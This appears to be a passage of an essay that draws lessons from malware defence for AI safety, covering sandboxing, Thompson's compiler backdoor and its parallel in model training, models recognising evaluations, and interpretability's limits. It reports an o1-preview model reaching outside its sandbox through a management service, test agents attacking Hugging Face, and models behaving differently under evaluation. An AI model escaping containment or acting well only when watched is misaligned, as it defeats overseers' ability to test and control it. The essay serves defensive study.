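Even if nobody can detect every harmful program, people can limit what such programs reach. Cohen concluded in 1987 that isolation was the only provably safe policy. If Anna shares programs with Ben, and Ben shares programs with Carla, a virus can travel from Anna to Carla. A computer that accepts nothing from outside avoids this but is much less useful. Cohen considered compromises, such as making a file unusable after people have passed it on a certain number of times.

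Developers of AI agents face the same trade-off, because agents are useful largely when they can access files, websites and other programs. Isolation can also fail. The agents in OpenAI's security tests were supposed to be separate, but they exchanged messages and attacked Hugging Face.

Williams-King and colleagues describe an earlier, harmless case. OpenAI gave its o1-preview model a hacking exercise, but the program the model was supposed to attack failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a management service outside its sandbox, and used that service to start the program. OpenAI had apparently run the test on an isolated network, which still contained the model.

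Cohen also observed that computers make no fundamental distinction between data and programs, since a file that one program displays as text may be instructions for another. Language models have a similar weakness because they receive the developer's instructions and the user's text as one sequence of tokens, so text that should only be data can act as a command. This makes it hard to contain a model by controlling who may give it instructions.

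One option is to restrict actions instead of instructions. Evans describes a simple version for ordinary programs, which redirects a program's writes to a temporary copy of the files and later deletes the copy. Another version could block only certain changes. Evans sees no theoretical reason why such monitoring couldn't be perfect, but someone has to define harmful actions without also blocking useful ones. For AI agents, Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests starting with monitors that need little compute and investigating only the actions they flag.

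### Thompson's compiler and the origin of a model

People can also judge software by its provenance. Spinellis mentions comparing files with versions known to be good, usually using a hash. This catches later tampering, but it doesn't help if the "good" version was already harmful.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an extreme example in 1984. It concerns a compiler for the language C and the program that checks passwords when people log in:

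1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret way in.
2. The attacker also makes the compiler recognise the source code of new compilers and add both changes to them.
3. The attacker compiles this version, then deletes the changes from the compiler's source code.

From then on, the source code of both programs is clean, but compiling it with the altered compiler still produces another altered compiler and a login program with a backdoor. Nobody can find the problem by reading the source code. Cohen, who summarised the idea that same year, wrote that it was unknown whether anyone had built such a compiler. He suggested rewriting the login program and the compiler so differently that the altered compiler wouldn't recognise them.

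Reproducible builds offer a partial defence. Developers publish their source code along with the exact tools and settings they used, so that anyone who compiles it should get the same file, byte for byte. If several people compile it independently and get a different file from the one on the official website, they know something is wrong. But if they all use Thompson's compiler, they will all get the same harmful file. To detect this, they need a second compiler that doesn't have the same alteration. They can use it to compile the suspect compiler's source code, use the resulting compiler to compile that source code again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler.

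The nearest equivalents in training would be these:

| Compiled software | Trained model |
|---|---|
| source code | training data, settings and random starting weights |
| compiler | the software and hardware that carry out the training |
| binary | finished weights |
| compiling again and comparing the bytes | training again and comparing the weights |

Repeating a large training run could cost about as much as the original, and small rounding differences could lead to different weights. Even an exact match would provide less assurance than it does for software. It would confirm that the stated data and settings produced these weights, but a person can't tell from reading the data what a model will learn, whereas a programmer can often tell from source code what a program will do. In AuditBench, for instance, the researchers had all the training data but discovered the faulty examples only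 after the models had started to invent user replies.

Thompson's compiler also has a parallel in AI. Developers use existing models to help make new ones, for example by having them write training examples, so a flaw in one model could reach the next. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, lists sabotage of a newer model's training among the dangers of advanced AI.

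Records of training could still be very useful. The scrambled circuits defeat every fast defender, but anyone who had the secret key that the attacker used to build them could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might similarly help with AI models. The later post describes a plan to watch training and record new structures as they form in the weights, before they become too tangled to read. But the post also says that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it this way. The plan is a reason to keep checkpoints and training data, but it isn't yet a method of checking a model.

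### Behaving well under observation

Even a well-contained test can mislead if the program detects that it is being tested. According to Williams-King and colleagues, some malware checks for a virtual machine by trying instructions that exist only in a particular brand, or by looking for a suspiciously small hard drive. Other malware avoids certain victims. Much Russian ransomware does nothing if it finds a Cyrillic keyboard, so an analyst using one might conclude that the ransomware was harmless.

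Language models can also recognise tests. Wiblin mentions that Apollo Research found that Claude could tell when it was being evaluated and could sometimes guess the evaluation's exact purpose. If a model can recognise a test, researchers can't assume that its behaviour in the test is typical, although it won't necessarily behave differently.

A malware sample that recognises a sandbox and does nothing looks like a harmless program, and a model that behaves well only during tests looks like a safe one. It is difficult to say whether this problem is more common in malware or in models, because analysts can count only the cases they have detected.

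Malware analysts have better ways than AI researchers to deal with a sample that checks whether it is being analyzed. They can run it on a physical computer, or find the instruction that performs the check and change the result. A model's recognition of a test may not be located in any one place. Google DeepMind's team expects that making tests more realistic will help in the short term but probably not in the long term, as models learn to recognize them anyway. It also recommends changing the model's activations to suppress the recognition, which other researchers have tried with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is closer to changing the result of a malware check, but it also changes the system under test, so researchers would need some evidence that the altered model behaves as the original would if it believed the situation was real.

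### How much assurance is realistic?

Nanda once hoped that researchers could fully reverse engineer AI models, but by July 2025, when he spoke to Wiblin, he thought that goal was probably dead. He now sees interpretability as having a "high chance of medium big deal" instead of a low chance of an enormous one. Understanding 90 percent of what a model is doing would help with testing, monitoring and investigating incidents, but as Wiblin put it, the deception could be in the remaining 10 percent. Hendrycks and Hiscott have a similar worry about unusual cases. Nanda doesn't consider this a weakness specific to interpretability, because he thinks no other method will provide guarantees either.

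He therefore recommends combining several imperfect safeguards. If three safeguards each missed 10 percent of dangerous actions, and their failures were independent, together they would miss only 1 in 1,000. If they all failed on the same actions, the second and third would add nothing. Google DeepMind's team makes a similar argument for interpretability, which tends to have different weaknesses from other methods.

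Simple tools may be enough for some of these safeguards. Nanda's examples include probes, which check a model's activations for a direction associated with a concept such as "this request is harmful". Probes identified harmful requests with 99.9 percent accuracy, even when jailbreaks had got past the model's usual refusals. They need far less compute than having a second language model read every request. But the base-rate problem remains, because most alarms could still be false if harmful requests are rare enough.

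Google DeepMind's team has adapted its research programme to these limits. It calls its approach pragmatic and aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Researchers look for strong evidence about why a model did one particular thing, and don't try to prove that it would never do anything harmful. Malware analysts can also be more confident when they find that a program is malicious than when they find nothing wrong, as Microsoft's tests of Project Ire showed.

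In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) doesn't think interpretability has produced a real success for AI safety yet, although he works in the field and is optimistic about its future. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it without analysing circuits or activations. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects such tests to stop being enough as the stakes rise.

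Williams-King and colleagues think that developers should try to get out of this contest. They argue that finding new jailbreaks takes much less effort than building defences, so attackers will keep winning. They compare the situation to programs in C and C++, where a mistake can let an attacker write into memory that should be off limits. Such mistakes account for about 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities, and decades of defences haven't solved the problem. Languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of them. The researchers want AI systems that are similarly safe by design, perhaps with mathematical proofs that they will stay within certain limits.

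David Krueger drew a similar distinction in 2022, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)*. Developers can build advanced systems that nobody understands and then reverse engineer them, or they can start with systems they understand and make them more advanced. Krueger thinks the second approach is better for safety, but that competition favours the first because the opaque systems are already more capable. He doesn't think developers have to choose only one, and he suspects that both face the same underlying difficulty.

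One reader replied that engineers already do a little reverse engineering whenever they look for a fault in a system they have built. Another argued that a sufficiently complex system would be hard to understand even if people had designed every part. A large program with good names and comments can still contain bugs, so its developers would need something like interpretability anyway. Krueger agreed that they would need to test it, but said that this didn't favour reverse engineering, because if people can't understand an explanation of such a complex system, it doesn't matter whether it came from the designers or from researchers who took the system apart.

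His answer is convincing about complexity, but it leaves out the practical advantage of reverse engineering, that it can be applied to the opaque systems people already use. Similarly, writing new code in Rust doesn't make the billions of lines of existing C code safe.

Safe design has a further problem that Rust mostly avoids. The designers of a programming language can define exactly which parts of memory a program may use. To prove that an AI system won't cause harm, someone would first have to define harm, and Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that human intentions are difficult to formalise. They mention systems that stay uncertain about what people want and therefore act cautiously, which would provide estimates of risk but no hard guarantee. Malware analysts have a smaller version of this problem. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages,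 which could be malware, an ad blocker the user chose to install, or something the user accepted in exchange for other software.
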